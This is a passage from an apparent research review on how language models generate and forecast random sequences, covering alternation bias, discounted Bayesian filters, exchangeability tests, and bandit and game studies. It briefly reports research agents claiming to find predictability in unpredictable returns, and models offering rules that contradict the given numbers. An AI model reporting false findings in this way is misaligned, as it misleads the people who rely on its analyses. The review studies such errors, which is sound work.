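A classifier could identify the configuration from the biases in 32 sequences with 77 percent accuracy. The configurations included different system prompts. One told the model to act as an "evil trusted confidant", and the classifier recognised models with this prompt 86 percent of the time. This instruction had nothing to do with coins but still changed how the models wrote random sequences, which a stable prior over coins would not explain.

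### Moving away from the last draw

Using ten digits instead of two symbols makes it easier to tell whether a model avoids recent outcomes in general or just alternates between two words. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked models to draw digits from 0 to 9 with equal probability. In some conditions, they made one call per digit and showed the model either all its earlier draws or only the last one. In another, they asked for 1,024 values in a single answer.

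They measured dependence by computing the *autocorrelation*, the correlation between draws a given number of steps apart, and by counting how often each digit followed each of the others.

| Model and condition | Frequencies of the digits | Dependence between draws |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, all earlier draws shown | Close to equal | Small negative correlations up to about ten steps apart; the next digit tends to be far from the last |
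| Gemini 2.5 Pro, last draw shown | Very unequal | Strong correlations that change sign at every step; draws jump between 1 or 2 and 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one long answer | Sometimes close to equal | In some answers, the values repeat every ten draws |
| Qwen3-32B, all or last draw shown | Unequal | Transitions favour certain digits |

In one of Gemini's histories with all earlier draws shown, for example, the first ten draws include every digit once, and so do the next ten. A fair process would do this about once in 7.6 million attempts. No digit follows itself in the first 200 draws, although a fair process would produce about 20 immediate repeats. The start of this history looks like draws from an urn without replacement, which is how Rabin explains the gambler's fallacy in people.

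Gemini correctly described the earlier draws as irrelevant in its reasoning, but its answers still tended to avoid the last digit. Sometimes its final answer differed from the number it had chosen in its reasoning. As with Jang and colleagues' survey results, describing a distribution correctly did not mean that the model could sample from it.

In *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) asked six models for random numbers in seven languages, making 75,600 calls in total. The models often gave the same few numbers, which varied with the language of the prompt. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes reasoned for minutes about dice, dates or Python code and still gave similar answers. Each call asked for a single number, so the study shows which numbers the models favor but not whether one draw affects the next.

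Most measurements on models released in 2026 do not show whether these models still alternate too much when they write a sequence. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that several models were close to fair on single coin tosses in one language but nearly always gave the same answer in another. Qwen 3.6 scored 0.99 for uniformity on random four-digit PINs, so not every model is poor at randomness. In Gu and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash each chose one of four supposedly equal options only about 0.1 percent of the time.

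We also cannot infer this from single draws. According to *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026), an earlier comparison found that numbers from separate requests passed fewer tests of their distribution than numbers generated together. A model that sees its earlier draws can balance them, which evens out the frequencies but makes the draws depend on each other.

### Explaining the alternation

One explanation is that models imitate human ideas of randomness. Their training text contains sequences that people made up or chose because they looked random. To test whether models reproduce fixed sequences, Van Koevering and Kleinberg gave five models the beginnings of their own earlier outputs and asked them to continue. The continuations agreed with the originals on about half the flips, and none matched exactly. This result is evidence against copying as a general explanation, but a model could still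 have learned the style of human sequences without memorising any.

In one exception, Llama 3 began 97 percent of its sequences with HTHH, and Llama 3.1 did not. The two models divide text into tokens in the same way, so the difference must have come from pretraining or post-training.

A second explanation is that models treat coins themselves as likely to alternate. If so, their forecasts of real flips should also favour alternation. The evidence so far suggests otherwise, since in Li and colleagues' test Llama-3.1-8B gave heads a higher probability when the record contained more heads. The model therefore looked more like it was inferring the coin's bias than predicting that heads and tails would balance out.

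The third explanation is post-training. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions, at two sizes. They asked for lists of ten random integers from 0 to 10 and counted the repeats in each list. In truly random lists, the most common number of repeats is three, and only 0.15 percent of lists have none. The most common number was also three for the base models, but zero for every post-trained model.

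This is strong evidence that post-training affects repetition, because the compared models started from the same pretrained weights. Supervised training on example answers changed the number of repeats less than the other post-training methods. Gu and colleagues found a similar difference in single draws. When they asked for a digit without reasoning, the most likely digit had a probability of 66 percent in Qwen3-8B and 69 percent in OLMo3-7B-Think, but less than 14 percent in the corresponding base models.

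Post-training may have strengthened existing habits instead of creating new ones. In West and Potts' test of single numbers, the post-trained models strongly preferred 7, which was also the base models' most common answer, though by a much smaller margin. A base model has to allow for many kinds of text after a request, including lists from software and lists that people made up, and post-training could make it favour the lists that people made up. Bigelow and colleagues suggest something similar, but also consider that post-training may teach models to avoid repetition in general.

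To separate these explanations, researchers could give the base and tuned versions of one model the same fixed beginnings, such as HHH and HTH, and compare the probabilities of the next flip. Fixed beginnings matter because models that write their own sequences soon have different histories. The prompt could attribute the flips to a person making them up or to a real coin. The explanations predict different results:

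| Explanation | Base model, person's sequence | Base model, real coin | Tuned model, real coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of people | Alternation bias | Little or none | Little or none |
| Expectation that coins alternate | Alternation bias | Alternation bias | Alternation bias |
| New habit from post-training | Little or none | Little or none | Alternation bias if the habit extends to forecasts |

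In the first column of the table, "alternation bias" in a made-up sequence means more switches than a fair coin would produce, not more than a person would. People alternate too much when they make up sequences, so a base model that expects them to is forecasting well.

Testing the model after each stage of post-training would show when the effect appears. The tests would also need to vary the symbols and separators, because omitting a few spaces reversed Llama 3's bias. The best-supported explanation so far is that post-training greatly strengthens the avoidance of repeats, at least in lists of numbers. We don't yet know whether post-training draws on human habits already present in the base model, and there is little evidence that models expect real coins to alternate.

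## How quickly models discount old evidence

When a model forecasts flips of an outside coin, the weight it gives to older flips indicates whether it expects the coin to stay the same. Suppose the record contains ten heads and ten tails. If one coin of unknown bias produced them all, the flips are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect their joint probability, and the (k+1)/(n+2) rule gives the next flip a 0.5 probability of heads. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) restates de Finetti's theorem, which gives the converse: any exchangeable process that can continue forever is a mixture of independent processes. A model that treats flips as exchangeable therefore forecasts as if it were estimating the fixed bias of one coin.

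Every exchangeable process is stationary, but some stationary processes are not exchangeable. In a Markov chain that tends to repeat its last symbol, for example, order matters. A model that gives recent flips extra weight may therefore be predicting as if each flip depends on the last few. If it treats the flips as independent, the extra weight makes sense only if the coin's bias may have changed since the older flips.

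### Fitting a discount factor

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) measured this discounting in open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. They read the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" directly from each model and rescaled them to sum to one. With no flips in the prompt, every model gave heads the higher probability on average across 50 phrasings. Some models split "tails" into two tokens, which suggests that the word was rarer than "heads" in their training text.

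Stating the coin's bias in the prompt hardly helped the base models, which still gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80 percent whatever the stated figure. Instruction-tuned models did slightly better, mainly when the stated figure was 0 or 100 percent. Showing the models actual flips had much more effect. Three flips were enough to bring Llama-3.1-8B's forecasts noticeably closer to the coin's true bias, although some error remained after 100. Size made little difference in the Pythia family, which ranges from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and the largest model was often worse than smaller ones at using the flips.

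Gupta and colleagues then gave the models a sequence of 100 flips and compared their forecasts at each step with those of a discounted Bayesian filter. The filter keeps a count α for heads and a count β for tails. After each flip it updates them by

$$\alpha \leftarrow \gamma\alpha + I(H), \qquad \beta \leftarrow \gamma\beta + I(T),$$

where I(H) is 1 if the flip was heads and 0 otherwise, and I(T) is the reverse. Its forecast for heads is α/(α+β). With γ = 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating for a coin with a fixed bias. With a smaller γ, the weights of past flips (1, γ, γ² and so on, starting from the latest) add up to 1/(1−γ), which is the filter's effective memory in flips.

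The fitted values of γ ranged from 0.31 to 0.91:

| Model | Fitted γ | Effective memory (flips) | Average forecast of a repeat on a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.91 | 11.2 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.88 | 8.4 | 0.56 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 | 0.56 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.69 | 3.2 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B, base | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.47 | 1.9 | 0.77 |
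| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | 1.5 | 0.84 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 0.31 | 1.4 | 0.85 |

The last two columns are calculated from γ and are not separate measurements. For comparison, the value of 0.94 that Meyniel and colleagues fitted to people's brain responses corresponds to a memory of about 17 sounds.

The more heavily a model discounts old evidence, the more a single flip can change its forecast. After a long run of heads, α is close to 1/(1−γ) and β is close to zero. A single tail changes them to γ/(1−γ) and 1, so the forecast for heads drops from nearly 1 to γ. That is 0.88 for base Llama and 0.47 for tuned Llama, so tuned Llama's forecast makes another tail slightly more likely than a head. Without discounting, the forecast for heads would still be 0.98 after 100 heads and one tail.

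On a fair coin, a filter that discounts old evidence shows persistence bias because it gives the last flip too much weight. Many tuned models show the opposite bias, alternation, when they write their own flips. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, close to the value for tuned Llama, the filter's forecasts eventually spread evenly between 0 and 1, and its expected loss is 1.44 bits per flip instead of 1.

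"Memory" may not be the right word for the result at the bottom of the table. With γ = 0.31, the last three flips have 69, 21 and 7 percent of the weight, so the filter mostly predicts a repeat of the last flip. A model with a prior favoring Markov chains with many repeats would make similar forecasts without assuming that the coin changes. The two differ in how they use the second-to-last flip. If a record ends in a tail, changing the flip before it from tails to heads raises the filter's forecast for heads by 0.21, but has no effect on a forecast from a known order-1 chain.

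### The coin in the experiment did change

Gupta and colleagues' sequence came from a coin that landed heads 75 percent of the time for the first 50 flips and 25 percent for the other 50, so some forgetting was correct. For flips like these, a discounted filter has its lowest expected loss when γ is roughly 0.9, close to the fitted values for tuned Mistral, base Llama and Phi-2. The other five models discounted old flips too heavily even for this sequence.

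The change also makes it hard to infer the models' priors. Suppose the ten heads in the 20-flip record all came before the ten tails. The base Llama filter, with γ = 0.88, gives another head a probability of 0.22. Another forecaster could give the same probability without ever discounting evidence about a fixed coin. Its prior would include a 1 in 1,000 chance that the coin was replaced once, at an unknown point, by another coin of unknown bias. After this record, its probability of a replacement would be twice that of no replacement.

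A forecaster that routinely forgets old flips can make the same forecast as one that has just detected a change. They would differ on a well-mixed sequence of heads and tails, where the forgetful forecaster would keep following the last few flips and the other would stay near 0.5. Fitting γ to only the first 50 flips, or to a coin that never changes, would be a much better test of whether a model expects change by default.

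Gupta and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning generally lowers γ. In the three pairs of base and tuned models for which they report both values, γ fell from 0.88 to 0.47 for Llama and from 0.49 to 0.31 for Gemma, but rose from 0.69 to 0.91 for Mistral. This is weak evidence, because at least two of three pairs would show a fall half the time even if tuning were equally likely to raise or lower γ. The pairs are better evidence against their suggestion that memory length is specific to the architecture, since the two versions of Llama have the same architecture but very different values of γ.

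In *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025) extended the method to a six-sided die and to numbers drawn from a normal distribution. They tested the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B. Every fitted γ was below 1. They report stronger discounting in the tuned models, which conflicts with Gupta and colleagues' result for Mistral. *Forgetting as a Feature* (2026) also describes inference in language models as exponential forgetting with a fitted γ.

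However, the processes that Zhang and colleagues used also changed halfway. After 50 observations, the die began to favour a different face, and the mean of the normal distribution jumped from 2 to −2. Interpreting γ therefore poses the same problem. They also report that the gap between a model and its best-fitting filter was typically less than 13 percent of the total error, and the rest was the gap between the filter and the true process. A sudden jump inflates this second gap because it makes any such filter wrong for a while, so the low percentage does not by itself show that the filter fits the model closely.

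Values of γ from the two studies aren't directly comparable either. Gupta and colleagues' filter discounts its starting prior along with the old flips, so after a long run of heads it assigns a probability near 1 to another head. Zhang and colleagues' filter raises the previous posterior to the power γ, which pulls it back towards a uniform distribution at every step. With γ = 0.5, it would assign another head a probability of only 0.75 after the same run.

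Neither study explains how a network discounts old evidence. Gupta and colleagues found almost no relationship between how much attention part of the sequence receives and how accurate the forecast is. Zhang and colleagues say much the same in their introduction, but their results for Llama on the die task include a correlation of −0.85 between attention to past evidence and the gap from the best-fitting filter.

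### Testing exchangeability

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used a coin that did not change, and their prompts said that the flips were independent and came from a coin with a fixed, unknown probability. They tested the *martingale property*, which every exchangeable forecaster has. For all k ≥ 1,

$$P(Z_{n+1}=z \mid z_{1:n}) = P(Z_{n+k}=z \mid z_{1:n}).$$

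Given the same n observed flips, the forecast for a flip far ahead must equal the forecast for the next one. Equivalently, a model can't learn about the coin by generating more flips itself. If its average forecast shifts as it generates them, it has treated its own output as evidence.

The researchers showed models 20, 50 or 100 coin flips and had them generate continuations, usually 200 per condition. Most models passed when the continuation was half as long as the sequence they were shown, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures were more common when it was twice as long. When the researchers had Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B generate continuations ten times as long, the share of ones rose steadily. Most models also failed on numbers from a normal distribution, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on a task about diagnosing patients.

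These failures show that the models were not exact Bayesian forecasters for a fixed coin, but they are weak evidence about whether the models forget old flips, because Gupta and colleagues' discounted filter has the martingale property too. With γ = 0.5 and a forecast of 0.5 after many flips, a head would raise the filter's forecast to 0.75 and a tail would lower it to 0.25. Since the filter assigns the two equal probability, its average forecast one step later is still 0.5. For any γ and any current forecast, the average next forecast equals the current one, even though the filter's forecasts depend on the order of the flips. Falck and colleagues also shuffled the observed flips before each continuation in this test, which would average out much of any recency effect.

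Falck and colleagues also ran a more informative test, which measures how much a model's continuations of a record of coin flips differ from each other. A forgetful model that generates its own flips tends to lock into all heads or all tails, because its short memory soon contains nothing else. Its continuations should therefore differ widely, even after a long record. For an exact Bayesian forecaster, the spread between continuations shrinks as the record grows. In Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, it shrank more slowly than it should have. This is consistent with forgetting, but forgetting can't be the whole explanation for GPT-3.5, whose continuations were too similar after short records.

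Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian forecasting for exchangeable data, and ask how much those effects increase the loss. They show that the average loss over different orders of the same data equals the loss of a forecast averaged over all the orders plus the extra loss from using a single order. For example, suppose the right forecast for heads on a coin flip is 0.7, and a model gives 0.6 for one order and 0.8 for another. The average forecast is exactly right, and using one order adds only 0.036 bits of loss per flip on average.

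After 256 flips, Qwen2.5-7B's log loss was 0.020 bits higher than a Bayesian forecaster's, and the 14-billion-parameter version's was 0.011 bits higher. (Chlon and colleagues first mixed in 1 percent of a uniform forecast to keep probabilities from getting too close to zero.) These differences are small, but log loss penalizes small errors in probability only lightly, and the smaller model's forecasts were still off by an average of 4 percentage points.

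The extra losses also limit how much these two models could be forgetting. On a fixed coin, a discounted filter with γ = 0.95 loses about 0.02 bits per flip, and one with γ = 0.88 loses more than twice that. So if forgetting caused all of Qwen2.5-7B's extra loss, its γ would be about 0.95, which corresponds to a memory of around 20 flips, far longer than the two flips fitted to tuned Llama. The models may differ, or a model may appear to forget faster on a changing coin than it does on a fixed one.

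### Overconfidence on a stable coin

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) tested seven instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each model saw 100 flips of a coin whose chance of heads was fixed at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and predicted the next flip as it went along. Forecasts for the three coins moved apart as flips accumulated, more clearly in larger models. But smaller models' forecasts often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger models' forecasts often moved towards 0 or 1 when the Bayesian forecast was still moderate.

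Forgetting does not explain the larger models' overconfidence. A discounted filter is often too extreme on a particular sequence, but its errors go in both directions. For a coin with a 0.75 chance of heads, its average forecast over many sequences is never above 0.75. Samanta and colleagues report averages over sequences, so any overshoot in their curves must have another cause. The cause may be sharpening, in which a model exaggerates whichever outcome is more common. For instance, a model that cubes the odds would turn 3 to 1 into 27 to 1, a probability of 0.96. Such a model could weigh all the flips equally and still be badly overconfident.

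This is another reason to be cautious about the lowest values of γ in Gupta and colleagues' table. γ is the only adjustable number in their filter, so lowering it is the only way to make the forecasts more extreme. A tuned model that sharpens its forecasts could therefore get a low γ even if its memory is long. Samanta and colleagues did not fit a discount factor, so their results can't show how much of each effect is present.

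The smaller models' caution is easier to reconcile with forgetting. A filter like Zhang and colleagues', which keeps returning to a uniform distribution, would make forecasts too close to 0.5 on average, but so would a model that gave all the flips too little weight. The smaller models' forecasts also sometimes differed visibly depending on whether the flips arrived one by one in a conversation or all together in a single prompt.

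### Topic changes, positions or tuning

Training text could have taught models to discount old evidence, because the topic of a document often changes without warning, and words from before the change are then less useful for predicting what follows. This is partly why Genewein and colleagues studied coins with changing biases. When the bias changed at regular intervals, their networks learned the schedule and predicted as well as a forecaster programmed to reset its counts at each change.

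*In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* describes similar behaviour in transformers trained on sequences of examples in which a linear rule changed once. Networks that were not given the time of the change made larger errors even before it happened, because their predictions had to allow for it. In a variant where the new rule was nearly the reverse of the old one, a network given the time of the change learned to use the old examples to predict the new rule, which it could not have done by simply discarding them. These experiments show that training on changing processes is enough to produce discounting, but not that topic changes in text produce it in language models.

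There is some evidence that favoring recent context helps models learn language. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) built a fixed recency bias into the attention of small transformers, which improved their language learning. The bias may have helped more with grammar, where nearby words matter most, than with changes of topic. A bias toward nearby words might still carry over to coin flips.

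Training can also reduce sensitivity to order. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) tested models fine-tuned to predict people's choices and shuffled each person's earlier trials 50 times. The order of those trials made almost no difference to the predictions when people picked the odd one out of three objects. It did matter when people chose between rewards at different times, a task in which each offer depended on the previous answer. Falck and colleagues fine-tuned a small version of GPT-3 on 10,000 sequences of independent flips. This brought it closer to the martingale property, though it still failed some checks.

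A second possible source is *positional encoding*, which gives a transformer each token's position. When Chlon and colleagues restarted Qwen2.5-7B's position numbers within each example in the prompt and changed nothing else, the variance of its forecasts across different orders fell by a factor of about 21. They also trained small transformers on independent flips. Order affected the forecasts with each of four common positional encodings, but not when the model had no positional encoding and its output averaged over positions.

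A network needs information about positions to favour recent flips, but whether it does so seems to depend mostly on what it was trained to predict. Chlon and colleagues conclude that the positional encoding is the source of order sensitivity. But in the small transformers with positional encoding, forecasts typically varied between orders by only 0.0001 to 0.001, compared with about 0.07 in Qwen2.5-7B. The tasks and networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to the encoding alone.

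Instruction tuning is unlikely to be the original reason models discount old evidence quickly, because base models such as Gemma-2-2B already had low values of γ. It may still strengthen the effect. Falck and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 deviated more from Bayesian forecasting than the largest GPT-3 model, and they named instruction tuning as a main difference between the two. But their tests measured several kinds of error at once, so the result doesn't show that tuning makes models discount old evidence faster.

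One experiment could separate the three explanations. Researchers would train small language models on the same documents arranged in two ways, with each training sequence either staying on a single topic or joining passages from different documents without any marker between them. They would use several positional encodings with each arrangement and test every model before and after the same instruction tuning. The test prompts would list flips of a coin whose bias stays constant. All the prompts would have the same number of heads and differ only in the position of one tail.

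A model with a prior for a fixed coin would make the same forecast wherever the tail was. With a γ of 0.88, the tail would lower the forecast for heads by 0.12 if it were the last flip and by 0.04 if it were the tenth from last. If only the last flip affected the forecast, the model would have a prior for repeats rather than for a changing coin. If the joined passages lowered γ under every encoding, topic changes in text would be enough to cause faster discounting. If γ depended mainly on the encoding, that would favour the second explanation, and if it fell only after tuning, that would favour the third.

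## Order seen in noise and the decisions it affects

A model that expects repeats from a fair coin makes one version of a more general error, which is to give a structured process more probability than the data and a reasonable prior warrant. If S is the claim that a sequence has some structure and x is the sequence so far, the size of the error is

$$P_{\text{model}}(S \mid x) - P_{\text{reasonable}}(S \mid x).$$

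A forecaster can respond correctly to misleading evidence and still believe in a pattern that isn't there. Suppose a reasonable forecaster assigns a prior probability of 0.01 to a process that alternates perfectly and 0.99 to a fair coin, and the coin happens to land HTHTHTHT. The forecaster should then raise the probability of alternation to 0.56. A model that started at 0.20 would reach 0.97, and only the 0.41 by which it exceeds the reasonable forecaster counts as seeing order in noise.

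Bayes' rule limits how often a forecaster can mistake a fair coin for a structured process. If the coin is fair, the odds in favour of structure have at most a 1/k chance of ever growing by a factor of k, however long the sequence is and whatever patterns the forecaster considers. A forecaster that gives structure a prior probability of 0.01 therefore has at most about a 1 percent chance of ever reaching even odds, and one that starts at 0.20 has at most a 25 percent chance. A model that confidently reports order in most random sequences must either have started with a high prior on order or not be following Bayes' rule. An earlier section described an extreme case, a forecaster whose prior covered only a repeating and an alternating chain and gave the fair coin no weight.

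### Simplicity priors

There are infinitely many possible patterns, so a prior has to favour some over others. A *simplicity prior* uses description length, as the shortest-program measure of randomness in an earlier section does. It halves a process's weight for each extra bit in the process's shortest description. Ray Solomonoff proposed a general theory of prediction along these lines in the 1960s.

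Five arbitrary numbers from 1 to 99 take about 33 bits to list. An arithmetic series whose first term and step are both between 1 and 9 takes 6.3 bits, plus a few more to name the type of rule. If the numbers fit such a series, the rule saves at least 20 bits, which favors it over chance by at least a million to one. A polynomial of degree four can pass through any five points, but its five coefficients usually take about as many bits as the numbers themselves, so a perfect fit is no evidence for the polynomial.

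This prior works well when the real process is simple, because a forecaster can then settle on it quickly. It misleads when a complicated process has a simple beginning. For example, joining one to five points on a circle with straight lines divides the circle into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, but six points give at most 31, not the 32 that doubling would predict. The choice of description language also matters more for short sequences. Translating from one language to another adds a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for a million coin flips but can outweigh all the evidence in 20.

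When a sequence is random, whether a predictor selects one rule or averages over many matters as much as its prior. If it always selects the shortest deterministic rule that fits the coin flips so far, it will forecast every flip confidently, switching to a new rule each time the old one fails. If it instead averages over all the rules that fit, its forecast stays closer to one half, because the many long rules disagree about the next flip.

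In 2023, Micah Goldblum and colleagues reported that language models tend to generate low-complexity sequences, even when randomly initialised. At least part of this tendency is therefore an inductive bias present before training. It is not necessarily an error, because most sequences that people write are far simpler than random strings, and a good predictor of text should give simple sequences higher probability. Whether a model overestimates order depends on its predictions for random sequences.

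### Rules reported for random numbers

In *The Idola Tribus of AI*, Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) showed five models five numbers from each of 724 series and asked them to explain the regularity. The title comes from Francis Bacon's name for the human habit of supposing more order in the world than there is. The series included arithmetic series, geometric series, series whose differences formed an arithmetic series, and versions of all three with one number off by 1. Another 100 were random but increasing, and 100 were simply random, such as 54, 1, 78, 7, 49.

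All five models explained every arithmetic series correctly, and at least 95 percent of the geometric ones. They did much worse on the random series, where either a rule that fitted or a statement that the series was random counted as a success. In a second run, the prompt added that the model could answer that the series was random if it found no significant regularity:

| Model | Success on random series, original prompt | Success when the prompt allowed "random" |
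|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8% | 83% |
| o3 | 52% | 94% |
| o4-mini | 43% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | 31% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0% | 86% |

The original prompt implied that a regularity existed, which justifies giving structured processes more prior weight. However, the failed explanations contradicted the numbers the model was given. A rule that cannot produce the data has zero posterior weight under any prior, so a strong prior for simple rules does not explain these failures. The models either did not check their rules or gave an answer they could have recognised as wrong. When o3 judged the answers, it accepted only 52 of its own 100 explanations of random series, which is some evidence for the second possibility.

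The second run suggests that most of the problem came from the instruction, at least in four of the models. Success on the properly ordered series did not fall, so permission to answer "random" did not make the models overlook clear rules. It may, however, have made them miss the rule in nearly ordered series. With that permission, o4-mini answered "random" for 59 percent of the difference series that had one wrong number, and Ishikawa and colleagues counted these answers as successes. Describing such a series takes about 13 bits plus the name of the rule, compared with 33 bits for five arbitrary numbers, so the evidence strongly favours a rule with one mistake.

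The study measured the models' explanations and did not ask them to predict the sixth number. A model could invent a far-fetched rule when asked for one and still give a forecast with suitably wide uncertainty. Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, found that most models they tested inferred unsupported connections more readily than people did. Their tasks covered associations between groups and traits and links between events in ambiguous stories, but not dependence over time.

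*Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) gave research agents 110 samples of financial returns that no predictor could forecast. The agents still reported success on 16 percent (Sol), 34 percent (Opus), 35 percent (Qwen3-32B) and 44 percent (Terra) of the samples. A standard statistical test with a nominal error rate of 5 percent gave a false positive on 8 percent of the samples.

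The instructions set no standard of evidence, so the agents had to choose their own. An agent that reports predictability whenever it seems slightly more likely than not will often be wrong without being irrational. But a Bayesian who starts with even odds will become more than 90 percent sure of predictability in at most 11 percent of random samples. If the agents were that sure of their conclusions, most of them were seeing order in noise.

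### Forecasts of persistent and independent series

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, measured forecasts directly, using an experiment that economists had designed for people. They simulated series with the rule

$$x_t = \mu + \rho x_{t-1} + \epsilon_t,$$

where ε is random noise and ρ is the persistence. At ρ = 0 the values are independent, and at ρ = 1 each value is the previous one plus noise. The researchers used six values of ρ and 100 series for each. They showed the models a chart of the first 40 values, asked for the next two, revealed one more value and repeated this for five rounds. How strongly the forecasts follow the latest value gives the *perceived* persistence.

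One-step-ahead forecasts from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro implied roughly the true persistence. Those from the smaller GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash implied too much, as people's forecasts do, and the error was largest when the true persistence was low. Because this bias appears in forecasts, a preference for gambling or exploring can't explain it. However, the models all date from 2024 or earlier, and size apparently made a big difference even among them.

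The larger models also seemed biased when forecasting five steps ahead, but the measure exaggerates small errors at that distance. The correct forecast depends on the latest value with a slope of ρ⁵, so Bini and colleagues took the fifth root of the slope in the models' forecasts to get the perceived persistence. If the forecasts for an independent series, where ρ is 0, had a slope of only 0.05, the perceived persistence would be 0.55. The models' forecasts may therefore have been nearly correct even when the perceived persistence was far from ρ.

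### Choices in bandit tasks

Most experiments on sequential decisions record a model's choices but not its predictions. A common example is the *bandit task*, in which a player repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown rewards. A choice can reflect a prediction, but it can also reflect exploration to gather information or a tendency to repeat the last choice.

In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 choose between two planets, X and Y, that sometimes held gold. The rewards were independent from trial to trial. Each model played 200 games of 100 trials in every condition. When each planet held gold on 25 percent of trials, the models almost always started with X and then rarely switched. At temperature 0, DeepSeek and Gemini switched after 3 percent of losses and GPT-4.1 after 9 percent.

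This apparent stubbornness did not reduce the models' expected reward, because every strategy earns an average of 25 rewards per 100 trials when the planets are equally good. When X gave a reward 75 percent of the time and Y 25 percent, the models chose X on at least 95 percent of trials at temperature 0 and came within a few rewards of the 75 that a player who knew the odds would expect. Because the models also tended to try X first, a version in which Y was better would have been a harder test.

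To infer the models' beliefs, Wang and colleagues fitted a learning rule that moves the chosen planet's estimated value a fraction A of the way towards each new reward. In the equal condition, A was between 0.09 and 0.22, which corresponds to discount factors of 0.78 to 0.91. The fit also limited how strictly choices could follow the estimated values. If one planet has an estimated value of 0.25 and the other zero, the fitted rule still switches about 22 percent of the time, far more often than the models did after a loss. The rule may be missing a tendency to repeat choices, which Wang and colleagues suggest adding. If the models have that tendency, the fitted values of A are unreliable evidence about their forecasts.

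Sticking with one option does more harm when rewards change. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared people with three commercial models and their "thinking" counterparts, which reason before answering, on two bandit tasks. In the first, two options had fixed average rewards for ten rounds. In the second, the average rewards of four options drifted for 300 rounds, so players had to recheck options they had abandoned. An option's distance from its long-run average tended to halve about every 42 rounds.

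Thinking raised the models' exploration to human levels in the first task. In the second, people were better than the models at seeking out options they were uncertain about, and people lost the least reward overall. A model would behave this way if it underestimated the drift, but also if it estimated the drift correctly and failed to plan. Zhang and colleagues estimated beliefs and strategy together from the choices, so their results do not show which explanation is correct.

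*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested how Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments, responds to a single, sudden change. Centaur's training data included a task with several reversals. In the test, the better of two options stopped being better after 50 trials. Across 32 runs, Centaur moved away from that option only weakly on average, and in some runs it didn't adapt. Predicting people's choices is easier than adapting to the change, since a simple model that repeats earlier choices predicts them reasonably well in this task. Centaur could therefore fit human data without having learned to detect a reversal.

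Two studies of a card-sorting task seem to disagree about how well language models handle changing rules. The player sorts cards by colour, shape or number, learns only whether each match was correct, and must notice when the rule changes. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), every model except DeepSeek needed fewer rounds than people to complete the first set. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025), all the models were much less accurate than people and kept making errors based on the old rule, no matter how long they had been exposed to the new one.

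The results are easier to reconcile than the titles suggest. The first set ends before the rule changes, so a model's speed on it measures how fast it finds a rule, not how fast it gives one up. Errors after a change are more relevant to a prior over change, but they are still choices, and a model that suspects the rule has changed might choose wrongly because it doesn't know which rule to try next.

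### A game that punishes predictability

In games, a player may need to be unpredictable. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested three open-weight models and three commercial ones on asymmetric matching pennies. In one version, the two players, Row and Column, received these prizes, with Row's first:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | $80, $10 | $10, $20 |
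| Row plays Bottom | $10, $20 | $20, $10 |

In equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy. Row must play Top half the time, because otherwise one of Column's choices would be better than the other. Column must play Left one time in eight, which makes Top and Bottom equally good for Row. If the $80 prize fell to $20, Row would still play Top half the time, and Column would play Left half the time.

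In the $80 version, all six models played Top as Row in 95 to 99.7 percent of decisions when they reasoned before answering. People chose Top 96 percent of the time in an earlier experiment. In a sample of replies, Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Claude Haiku 5.5 worked out the equilibrium and then argued for a single action.

However, Top can be the right choice. It earns Row more on average than Bottom whenever Column plays Left more than one time in eight, and GPT-6 Luna played Left 23 percent of the time as Column. Against such an opponent, Top earns about $26 on average and Bottom about $18. The models may have forecast their opponent well and chosen Top for that reason, but Foster did not ask them for forecasts. The models also made each decision only once, in a new conversation, so the game doesn't measure their expectations over time.

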